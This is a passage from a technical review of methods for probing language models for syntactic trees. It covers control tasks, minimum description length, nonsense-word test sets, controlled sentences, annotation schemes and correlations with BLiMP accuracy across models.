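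(The paper's prose credits the default bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7. Its table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the input during training.)

For tags, adding a hidden layer raises the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6, so the extra flexibility mainly helps the probe memorise. A probe with 10 hidden units is almost as accurate as one with 1,000, so most of that flexibility is unnecessary. Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes at the time, did not make the hidden-layer probes for tags more selective. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did make probes for edges more selective.

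The edge results are less reassuring, because even the bilinear probe gets 82.4% of the arbitrary attachments right, and the hidden-layer probe learns them slightly better than it learns English syntax. Low selectivity shows that a probe had the capacity to reach the real answers by memorising, but does not prove that it did.

Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, but it is closely related to the bilinear one. Its squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² expands to the squared lengths of Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ plus the term −2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ), which is bilinear. The structural probe has less freedom, because the same matrix B determines all the terms and must fit whole-number distances. Limisiewicz and Mareček obtained a weak correlation of 0.24 on random trees, which also suggests that the probe memorises little.

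The comparison with the untrained layer gives better evidence that ELMo helps the probe recover the real edges. On the untrained layer, the bilinear probe recovers 79.9% of the real edges and 84.2% of the arbitrary ones. On ELMo's first layer, it recovers 89.7% and 83.0%. Training made the real edges much easier to recover and the arbitrary ones slightly harder. If ELMo had only made words easier to identify, both scores should have risen.

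The two linear probes for tags that had nearly equal accuracy also differ in selectivity, which is 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must get more of its accuracy from something else, presumably part of speech itself.

### The argument that every network encodes syntax

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. They see no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task. They developed the argument for word labels, but it applies equally to trees. It has three premises.

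1. Activations encode a property to the extent that they carry information about it. The measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces one's uncertainty about the property.
2. Processing cannot add information. Whatever a network computes from a sentence, the result cannot reveal more about the tree than the sentence itself does.
3. Different sentences produce different activations, so it is possible in principle to compute the sentence back from them.

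Let T be the tree, S the sentence and R its activations, and write I(T; S) for the information that S carries about T. By the second premise, I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). By the third, S is itself something one can compute from R, so the second premise also implies that I(T; S) cannot exceed I(T; R). The two quantities must be equal. "BERT encodes syntax" is therefore true before anyone runs an experiment, and equally true of any reversible scrambling of the text. (Causal methods face a similar threat of triviality if they may match activations to a hypothesis through an arbitrarily flexible map.)

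By the same reasoning, the best probe is the most accurate one, however large. Suppose a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns probability 0.8 to the correct answer leaves −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits of uncertainty, which shows that the activations carry at least 0.68 bits. A stronger probe that assigns 0.95 leaves 0.07 bits and raises the lower bound to 0.93. Apart from sampling error, no probe's bound can exceed the true value, so a higher bound is a closer estimate.

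Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A control task gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, whereas in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A lookup table would solve the task perfectly, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, even though learning a language involves a lot of memorising. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their hidden-layer probe often mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name to make a distinction that might not be present in ELMo itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe made fewer errors overall and so better shows what the activations contain.

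The argument is valid, and its third premise is better supported than it was in 2020, when Pimentel and colleagues had to assume it for BERT. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to next-word models, under mild conditions, both before and after training. Its coverage of untrained models creates a problem for the first premise. If mutual information is the measure, a trained network and an untrained one encode exactly the same amount of syntax, so the gap of almost 23 points between BERT-large and Hewitt and Manning's random network has nothing to do with encoding. Yet most people who ask whether a network represents trees want to know about such gaps.

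The number 391 fully determines its prime factors, 17 and 23, but finding them still takes work. The same is true of recovering a network's input from its activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2's activations permit only one correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues use an algorithm that recovers a text word by word, trying candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the activation at that position. The algorithm needs the activations at all positions, and the researchers leave an efficient method that uses only the last one to future work.

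The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues also showed the difference between carrying information and making it accessible. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot carry less information than fastText, because its activations identify the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet with the strongest probes they could train, BERT appeared to carry more information about part-of-speech tags in only five languages. In Turkish it appeared to carry 4.2% less. For dependency-edge labels, BERT appeared to carry more in every language, but by 12% at most, in English. The negative results arose because the probes had too little data to extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should study *ease of extraction*, and said they knew of almost no attempts to define it.

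### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed such a definition. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a label to which the probe assigns probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice has to send that too. The total is the *description length*:

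L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an activation, yᵢ is its label, L(probe) is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the sum runs over all the labels. A probe that memorises makes the second part small, but is expensive to send.

Describing the probe can be avoided by letting Bob train it himself. In this *online code*, Alice sends a first block of labels without any help. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the length is

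L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

with the sum running over the later blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 labels that state whether a word's head is to its left or its right, so each costs 1 bit without a probe. In network A, a probe trained on 100 labels already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. In network B, it gives 0.6 at that point and reaches 0.9 only after 500 labels.

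| Block | Network A (bits) | Network B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels, no probe | 100 | 100 |
| Next 400 labels | 61 | 295 |
| Last 500 labels | 76 | 76 |
| Total | 237 | 471 |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the description length for B is twice as long because its probe needed more examples to learn the rule.

Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Their first method encodes the probe explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The table gives results for real tags, then for Hewitt and Liang's control tags, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

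| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Code that describes the probe | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but encoding the random tags requires over 60% more bits. Description length also ranked the two kinds of tags much more consistently than accuracy did. Across ten probe sizes and depths, description length on the word vectors favoured the real tags every time, while accuracy favoured the random tags in eight cases. The first method also removes units that the probe does not need, so nobody has to search for a small probe. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

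Description length answers the objection of Pimentel and colleagues, since two networks can carry equal information but differ greatly in how many bits it takes to extract it. It also shows a larger gap between trained and untrained networks than accuracy does. In predicting the names of grammatical relations, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 94.0% accuracy, and one on a randomly weighted version reached 90.3%. The online code was 74,000 bits for the trained network and 106,000 bits, or 43% more, for the untrained one. For word vectors without context, it was 175,000 bits. About two thirds of the total reduction therefore came from mixing in the neighbouring words, which random weights can do, and the remaining third came from training.

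These relation labels belong to pairs of words that the researcher has already selected, so they do not test whether ELMo finds the edges. A short code also does not rule out that the network only sorted words into classes. "An article attaches to the next noun" is a short rule, and a probe could learn it with a short code once the network had sorted the words. Preferring simple probes is also risky because a network may store structure in a form they miss, and some experiments that edit activations have worked better with non-linear probes.

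### Control scores also depend on the network

Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels measures only what the probe itself can learn, since no network can have learned those labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. It used a linear probe, a probe with hidden units, and a new method without a separate probe. The new method trains vectors that are placed before the input and lead GPT-2 itself to output the label. The table gives accuracies in percent.

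| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. From one network to the other, it falls by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the probe with hidden units and 67 for prompting. To memorise a tag for "dog", a probe must recognise "dog" from the activations, and some activations make this easier than others.

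Hewitt and Liang's experiment showed the opposite effect, with their linear probe scoring 75.7% on control tags with the untrained layer and 71.2% with ELMo's first layer. This is likely because their untrained layer received ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights. Either way, a difference in selectivity between two networks or layers may only mean that words are easier to identify in one of them, so selectivity is safer for comparing probes on the same activations.

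Even there, selectivity can conflict with the untrained baseline. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own. But on random GPT-2 it barely improves on always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it does the least. Li and colleagues trust the second result. The conflict may arise because prompting's trained vectors alter the network's computation while it runs, leaving no clear boundary between what the network contributes and what the method adds.

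### Controls for properties that do not belong to words

Hewitt and Liang tied their random labels to words because tags mostly depend on the word, which makes words the obvious thing for a probe to memorise. Many properties that researchers now probe for do not depend mostly on individual words. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still presents selectivity as the standard check and describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. That description does not specify what counts as an input, and that choice determines what the control can detect.

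*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gave each multiple-choice question a random answer from A to D and tested its probes on questions outside their training set. Memorising the training answers doesn't help with new questions, so even a probe with unlimited memory should score about 25%, the chance level. This control can expose a leak between the training and test questions, but it cannot measure how much the probe can memorise.

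In other cases the obvious shortcut is to predict labels from position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines small networks that process sequences such as strings of nested brackets, where some labels are more common at certain positions. Its control gives one sequence the complete series of labels from another, which preserves how labels vary with position but breaks their link to the content. On brackets, the control probes averaged about 24%, the score position alone would give, while the real probes reached 100%.

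Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, separated two ways a probe can exploit position. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. A probe then had to predict which activations led the model to the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might make its predictions merely by estimating how far into the reasoning each activation occurred.

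One of their controls gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while the controls reached 0.615 and 0.552. Position therefore accounts for a small part of the score. The analogous control for a tree probe would shuffle tree distances among pairs of words equally far apart in the sentence.

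*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12 properties while the Pythia language models were in training, and defined decodability as selectivity. It kept the original control design for tree depth, where each distinct word receives a random depth, and extended it to statistics about pairs or triples of words by giving each distinct pair or triple its own random value. The depth control faces a more serious form of the objection about "love", because the real depth of "dog" changes from sentence to sentence while its control depth never does. The control is therefore more consistent than the real task, and a probe that decodes real depth imperfectly could have negative selectivity without having memorised anything.

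Control tasks can still catch mistakes that have little to do with words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could predict an object's colour, counting a probe as correct if the answer was among its top ten predictions. The probes were correct at least 82% of the time in all six language models. But there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well just by learning which colours occur. The control probes matched or beat the real ones in every model, scoring 88.2% against 82.4% in one version of Llama, and the paper withdrew all six positive results. On another task, though, selectivity reached 77 points.

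In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) chose not to use control tasks. They trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word and tested them on words absent from the training set, so memorising the count for each word would not help. This guards well against memorising, but not against a probe that learns a general rule. It is also hard to apply to trees, because words like "the" and "near" occur in too many sentences to confine to one set, and the simplest attachment rules depend on those words.

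A control for trees needs a task that is as learnable as the real one but that training gave the network no reason to learn. Jin and Rinard (2024) worked out the conditions for such a task in an artificial setting in *Latent Causal Probing*. They used a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example contained the starting grid, the final grid and the instructions, but never the grids in between. They then tested whether a probe could read those intermediate grids from the model's activations.

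Suppose the control task asks where the robot would be if "turn left" and "turn right" had swapped meanings. A probe that follows the instructions on its own will find both tasks equally hard. A probe that relies on the model's record of the robot's movements should do better with the real meanings, since those are the ones the model learned. Jin and Rinard proved that a higher score on the real task shows a contribution from the model if the alternative meets two conditions:

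- A model and probe that both learn the alternative meanings must do at least as well as a model and probe that both learn the real ones.
- A probe for the alternative meanings, on a model trained with the real ones, must do at least as well as a probe for the real meanings on a model trained with the alternative.

Swapping left and right satisfies both conditions by symmetry. Once the conditions hold, a researcher has to train the probe twice but doesn't have to retrain the model. Such an alternative is hard to find for a natural language. Jin and Rinard ask what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and nobody can generate that text the way they can generate programs for a robot whose left and right are swapped.

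## Is the recovered structure syntax or something correlated with it?

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary answers, but a probe can get trees right without memorising. It might connect words that tend to occur together, such as "dog" and "barks", or words that stand next to each other. Neither cue helps with randomly assigned answers, so a probe that relies on them will do well on the real task and badly on the control task. Its high selectivity will then look like evidence of syntax.

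In an experiment that Kulmizev and Nivre review, Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, on sentences with shuffled words. A probe still decoded dependency trees from these models with considerable accuracy. It did so even from a model trained on words drawn at random, which contain no grammar to learn. This suggests that a probe can recover much of a sentence's structure without any help from grammar, so researchers need test sentences on which syntax and the cues correlated with it predict different trees.

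### Sentences without meaning

Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, but any English speaker can tell that "ideas" is the subject of "sleep". *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* applies the same idea to probes. Maudslay and Cotterell took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a collection of online text with Universal Dependencies trees, and replaced many of the words with invented ones. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

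The invented words came from a small, plausibility-checked subset of a database of 358,534 one-syllable nonwords. Hand-written rules added regular English endings, which gave 2,377 forms, each with a detailed part-of-speech tag such as "plural noun". A nonword could only replace a real word with the same tag. For example, "The dog near the cats barks" might become "The splonk near the frives drulls". The function words, endings, word order and syntax tree stay the same.

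Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and the simple parser, which uses the same distance formula, by UUAS. On Jabberwocky sentences, the parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. It still beat the baselines for all three models, and on BERT it was 20.4 points ahead of a probe trained on word vectors that record only the word and its position.

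The structural probe did worse. One of its baselines ignores the words and predicts a tree made of the edges most common in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from connecting each word to the next.

Even on ordinary sentences, the leads over the baseline are small, given that the baseline uses only the number of words. It does well because some tree shapes are much more common than others. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if we ignore the direction and type of each edge. With directions and 36 edge types, it has more than a billion, so a test that scores both is much harder to pass by guessing a typical shape.

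The drop shows that the probes had been using information that real words carry, but not all of that information is meaning. English speakers know that "give" can take two objects but can't know this about an invented verb, so the test also removes some grammatical information. Meaning also sometimes determines which tree is correct. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", an example from Kulmizev and Nivre, "from the room" could describe the chase or the cat, and readers choose the more plausible option. Once the words are nonsense, both trees are reasonable, so even a perfect parser would lose points because the test accepts only the original one.

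Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about whether BERT encodes syntax, because the probes may be at fault. They think a fair test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few nonwords to do that.

In a later test, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with real words from elsewhere in the same collection of trees, rather than invented ones. Each replacement had to have occurred with the same part of speech, relation to its head and kinds of dependents as the original word, so a verb with an object could be replaced only by another verb that takes one. Further rules handled details such as the choice between "a" and "an". The procedure changed between 36% and 47% of all words, depending on the language.

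Native speakers rated 73% of the resulting German sentences grammatical, 78% of the English and 87% of the French. For an older method that matches only parts of speech and word forms, the figures were 10% for German, 36% for English and 0% for French. The samples were small, at 30 to 153 sentences per language.

Arps and colleagues trained linear probes on multilingual BERT and on mGPT, a multilingual next-word model, to predict directed trees with named relations. The table gives the percentage of words for which the probe found the correct head, on the original test sentences and on their nonsense versions.

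| Language | BERT, original | BERT, nonsense | mGPT, original | mGPT, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

On the nonsense version, the probes kept 79% to 96% of their original scores. The replacements did disrupt the usual word pairings, since both models gave the nonsense version a lower probability than the original in the great majority of cases. The probes also outscored probes on untrained networks and on word vectors without context. The smallest lead was 15.9 points, on a measure that requires both the head and the relation to be correct.

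These losses are much smaller than the 15.4 points in the Jabberwocky experiment, although the probes and measures differ. Scores fell further when Arps and colleagues chose replacements by part of speech and ignored grammatical relations. Some of the loss in earlier tests therefore probably came from disturbing the grammar rather than removing the meaning. Disturbed grammar may also explain some of the remaining loss, since speakers judged between 13% and 28% of the new sentences ungrammatical, depending on the language.

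mGPT lost more than BERT in every language, probably, Arps and colleagues suggest, because a next-word model can't use the words that follow. Typical word pairings can't explain most of what these probes recover from either model. But replacing words leaves their order intact, so a probe could still do well by connecting nearby words of suitable classes.

### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

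*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tests this possibility. The researchers trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank. They tested the probes on unseen sentences from the treebank and on 80,000 artificial ones. They used a small grammar to generate the artificial sentences from four patterns, which let them vary one property at a time.

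| Pattern | Example | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The dog loudly and happily barks | Distance from subject to verb, with no other noun between them |
| Prepositional phrases | The dog near the cats barks | Distance and the number of intervening nouns |
| Clause inside a clause | The dog that the cats chase barks | Depth, while the innermost subject and verb stay adjacent |
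| Clause after a clause | The cats think that the dog barks | Depth, at a constant distance from subject to verb |

The last three patterns nest clauses one to three levels deep, and three levels are already hard for people to understand. For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the predicted tree contained the edge between a subject and its verb.

Distance in word order had the largest effect. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject was three words from the verb, with only adverbs in between. These simple sentences contain only one noun, so confusion with another noun can't explain the drop. The probes were trained on text in which most linked words are neighbours, and they seem to have learned that pattern.

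On real text, accuracy also fell as the head of an edge got further from the root. At a depth of 10, the trained probe did no better than a spanning tree built from the raw activations, so the linear map added nothing. Such depths are unusual, as the trees in this collection average only about 3.5 edges high. But accuracy fell with depth in the artificial sentences too. In clauses that follow one another, the probe did best on the first and last subject–verb pairs and worst in the middle. In nested clauses, the deepest subject and verb are also the closest together, and the probe did better on them than on the outer pairs, so distance outweighs depth when the two conflict.

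A single intervening noun was enough to cause errors. In sentences like "The dog near the cats barks", the probe tended to connect "barks" to both "dog" and "cats". A tree can't contain a loop, so these two edges rule out the true edge between "dog" and "cats". The probe also often missed the edge between the preposition and its noun. It produced more wrong trees than right ones for this pattern. The problem was less severe in BERT-large, the only masked model of the three.

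These errors don't come from word order alone. The probe made more of them when both nouns were singular or both plural, as in "The dog near the cat barks", where the verb form fits either noun. Sentences with one singular and one plural noun have the same word order, so the probe must be using number as well. It also made more errors when the verb form was ungrammatical. People show similar effects of intervening nouns and wrong verb forms, but readers have no difficulty with a single prepositional phrase.

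The predictability of the words hardly affected accuracy. The researchers measured it by *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word in its context. On real text, accuracy was about the same for expected and unexpected words. In the artificial sentences, it rose slightly with the head's surprisal and fell with the dependent's. This is consistent with the modest losses on nonsense sentences, but it is weaker evidence than those losses that the probe doesn't rely on word pairings, because a word can be predictable from the topic or a set phrase without being specially associated with its head.

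Overall, the probes far outperformed word order and the raw activations, so rules about neighbouring words can't account for most of their success. The probes recover something that matches the annotated tree well for short, shallow links, but the match gets worse as links get longer or deeper. An average score over ordinary text hides this pattern because most of the links are short.

### Which tree?

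All these experiments treat one annotated tree as correct. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* compares Universal Dependencies (UD), which makes content words the heads, with SUD, a variant that makes many function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs, the heads instead. The researchers trained structural probes for both schemes on multilingual BERT and on ELMo models in 13 languages.

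UD trees were easier to recover than SUD trees on average. For BERT, the advantage was 3 percentage points at the seventh layer and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese it exceeded 10 points. SUD trees tended to be easier to recover in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, and neither had a clear advantage for Korean.

UD's advantage over SUD may come from the shape of its trees, not from BERT organising sentences around content words as UD does. SUD trees average 5.9 edges in height and UD trees 4.2, because each function word that becomes a head adds a level. UD's advantage was greater in languages whose trees gained more height under SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Trees for languages like Basque and Turkish barely change, because these languages use word endings where English uses prepositions.

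Depth also caused errors in the artificial sentences, which suggests that the preference belongs at least partly to the probe. The researchers' comparison with full parsers also supports this. When they trained parsers that could adjust BERT's weights, the parsers found the correct head for 89.9% of words under UD and 89.6% under SUD, which was not a statistically significant difference. SUD trees are therefore harder to fit as squared distances under a linear map, but no harder to learn in general. Distance in word order can't explain the result, because linked words are slightly further apart under UD (3.1 words on average, compared with 3.0).

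A successful UD probe therefore doesn't show that the network uses UD's analysis. The network might represent the facts the schemes agree on, such as which noun is the subject, and enough information about function words to reconstruct either tree.

It might also represent distinctions that neither scheme records. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tests for one of these in 13 next-word models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers trained structural probes on UD trees and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions. They compared the predicted distance between the second subject and its verb across the three questions in each set.

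| Question | Words between subject and verb | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see **him eat**? | 0 | Baseline |
| What did she expect **him** to **eat**? | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think **he ate**? | 0 | Shorter |

The highlighted words in the questions are, by design, always one edge apart under UD. But in most layers of each of the 13 models, the predicted distance was longer than the baseline with "to eat" and shorter with "ate". The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one.

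The researchers' explanation for both effects draws on *phase theory*, from Chomsky's later work. In this theory, grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases, and the inside of each phase becomes inaccessible once the phase is complete. On the researchers' analysis, a clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", forms a phase that contains both words. In "him to eat", a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", and no larger phase within the clause contains both. Both effects would follow if words that share a phase have more similar activations. This is an extra assumption, because phase theory describes grammatical operations rather than activations, so the researchers call their account one possible explanation.

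There are simpler explanations. "He" and "ate" have the usual forms of a subject and verb, while "him" usually marks an object. The probe learned from ordinary text, so it may simply have placed typical subjects closer to their verbs. The effect held for nearly all 20 verbs in the experiment, so it doesn't come from a few common word pairs, but it could still come from a pattern across whole classes of words. The researchers recognise a version of this objection and try to answer it with an intervention on the network. They also ran a control that kept the main verb the same, comparing "expect he ate" with "expect him to eat". "He" and "ate" were again closer in every model, but the extra "to" in the second phrase could also explain this result.

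The premise that UD distance stays constant is also uncertain. The paper notes a rival analysis in which "him" is the object of the first verb, which puts it two edges from "eat". The researchers checked the distances with an automatic parser that uses a slightly different scheme, which they believe agrees with UD on the relevant edges. But if the training trees follow the rival analysis for both "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", only the pair in "he ate" would be one edge apart. That would explain its shorter distance, and "to" would explain the longer distance in "expect him to eat". Checking how the training trees annotate such sentences would settle the question. Until then, the consistent result across 13 models shows that the probe's distances depend on clause type, but not that the networks encode phases.

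### Small changes to the input

If a probe recovers syntax, replacing a word with another of the same kind should leave the predicted tree nearly unchanged. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested this by replacing up to three words per sentence with synonyms from WordNet. They used an automatic parser to select replacements that changed the parse tree as little as possible. They tried several altered versions of each sentence and recorded the one that lowered the probe's score the most.

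With up to two replacements, BERT's UUAS fell by 16 points at the last layer and by 28 points at the ninth layer from the end. RoBERTa's fell by 18 to 21 points. Word vectors that ignore context were about as fragile, with GloVe losing 24 points and Word2Vec 11. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that syntactic representations in neural networks are brittle.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The reported loss is the worst of several attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the average losses on nonsense sentences. The replacements were also imperfect. "Environment Canada" became "surround Canada", and "close to the Hudson River" became "finis to the Hudson River", which would confuse a human reader too.

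A bigger problem is that the probes could do some of the parsing themselves. Each was a three-layer network with about 10 million weights, roughly 150 times as many as a structural probe with 64 rows on BERT-large. On unaltered sentences, the probes did only slightly worse with GloVe and Word2Vec than with BERT and RoBERTa. But GloVe and Word2Vec give a word the same vector in every sentence, so their vectors can't contain the tree of any particular sentence. The probes must have worked out those trees from the words, so when the words changed, the probes' own parsing was at least part of what failed. La Malfa and colleagues repeated the experiments with linear probes, but released those results only with their code.

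Their results also depend on the measure used. UUAS fell by 11 to 28 points, but the correlation between predicted and true distances fell by less than 0.01. They give an example of two clearly different four-word trees whose distances have a correlation of 0.65. The correlation can therefore stay high even when the tree is rearranged.

### What a failure counts against

When a probe connects "barks" to "cats", the network may have failed to compute the right edge, the probe may have missed it, or the annotation may include an edge that the network does not need to represent. Comparing probes on the same activations can help separate these explanations. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as the distance between subject and verb grew. Both probes used the same activations and annotation, so at least some of the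 structural probe's errors on long links came from the probe itself.

Comparisons between networks suggest that the networks themselves are a second source of error. Probes of the same design made fewer errors with intervening nouns on BERT-large than on the next-word models, and Arps and colleagues' probes lost less accuracy on nonsense sentences with BERT than with mGPT. These networks also differ in size and training data, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of seeing the following words. The annotation matters most in sentences with more than one reasonable tree and where UD and SUD disagree. It can't explain the missing edge between "dog" and "barks", which both schemes include.

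Training a probe on difficult sentences would be a more direct test. If the probe then found the right edges in new sentences of other kinds, the information must already have been in the activations. The Jabberwocky and controlled-sentence papers both suggest such training. But extra training also gives the probe more opportunity to learn to parse, so the test would need the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

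Kulmizev and Nivre point out that a single sound positive result can show that a model can learn some aspect of syntax, while no number of negative results can show that it cannot. By that standard, the failures on hard sentences are weak evidence that these networks lack trees. They are much stronger evidence against taking the probe's output as the network's own analysis of a sentence. Doing so is unsafe for long or deeply nested sentences, whether the error comes from the probe or the network. The network's verb predictions offer a partial check. If Llama-2 gives "barks" a higher probability than "bark" after "The dog near the cats", but the probe connects the verb to "cats", then either the probe has missed the edge between "dog" and the verb or the model predicted the verb without that edge.

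## Do models with more decodable trees behave more grammatically?

If language models use their trees to choose words, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Researchers can test this without altering any activations. They measure how well a probe recovers trees from each of many models and how grammatical each model's predictions are, then check whether the two scores correlate.

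### Minimal pairs

The second score usually comes from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

In this pair, "prints" is the subject and "vase" is an attractor. A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. The probability of a single sentence is weak evidence about grammar, because it also depends on the sentence's length, how rare its words are and how plausible its content is. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all of this, so any difference in their probabilities should come mainly from the verb form.

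*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words to generate 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. Individual English speakers chose the sentence labelled grammatical 88.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, so familiar word combinations are not enough for most of the benchmark.

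### A comparison of 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compares the two scores across 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one are next-word models such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. Seven process the whole sentence in both directions, as BERT does, and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs.

The researchers trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, its orthogonal variant and a *head-word probe*, which predicts each word's head. For each model, they chose the layer where the trees were easiest to recover from ordinary text. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair.

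A model with better activations in general might do well on both the syntax probes and BLiMP, even if its trees had no effect on its grammatical behavior. The study therefore includes a control probe whose task involves no syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are the same in every sentence. If this probe predicts BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntax probes do, a correlation between the syntax probes and BLiMP is weak evidence about trees.

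For each probe, the researchers fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The slope β₁ is the expected difference in accuracy between two models whose probe scores differ by one unit. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if probe score and accuracy were unrelated. Adjusted R² estimates the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the line explains almost nothing.

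| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

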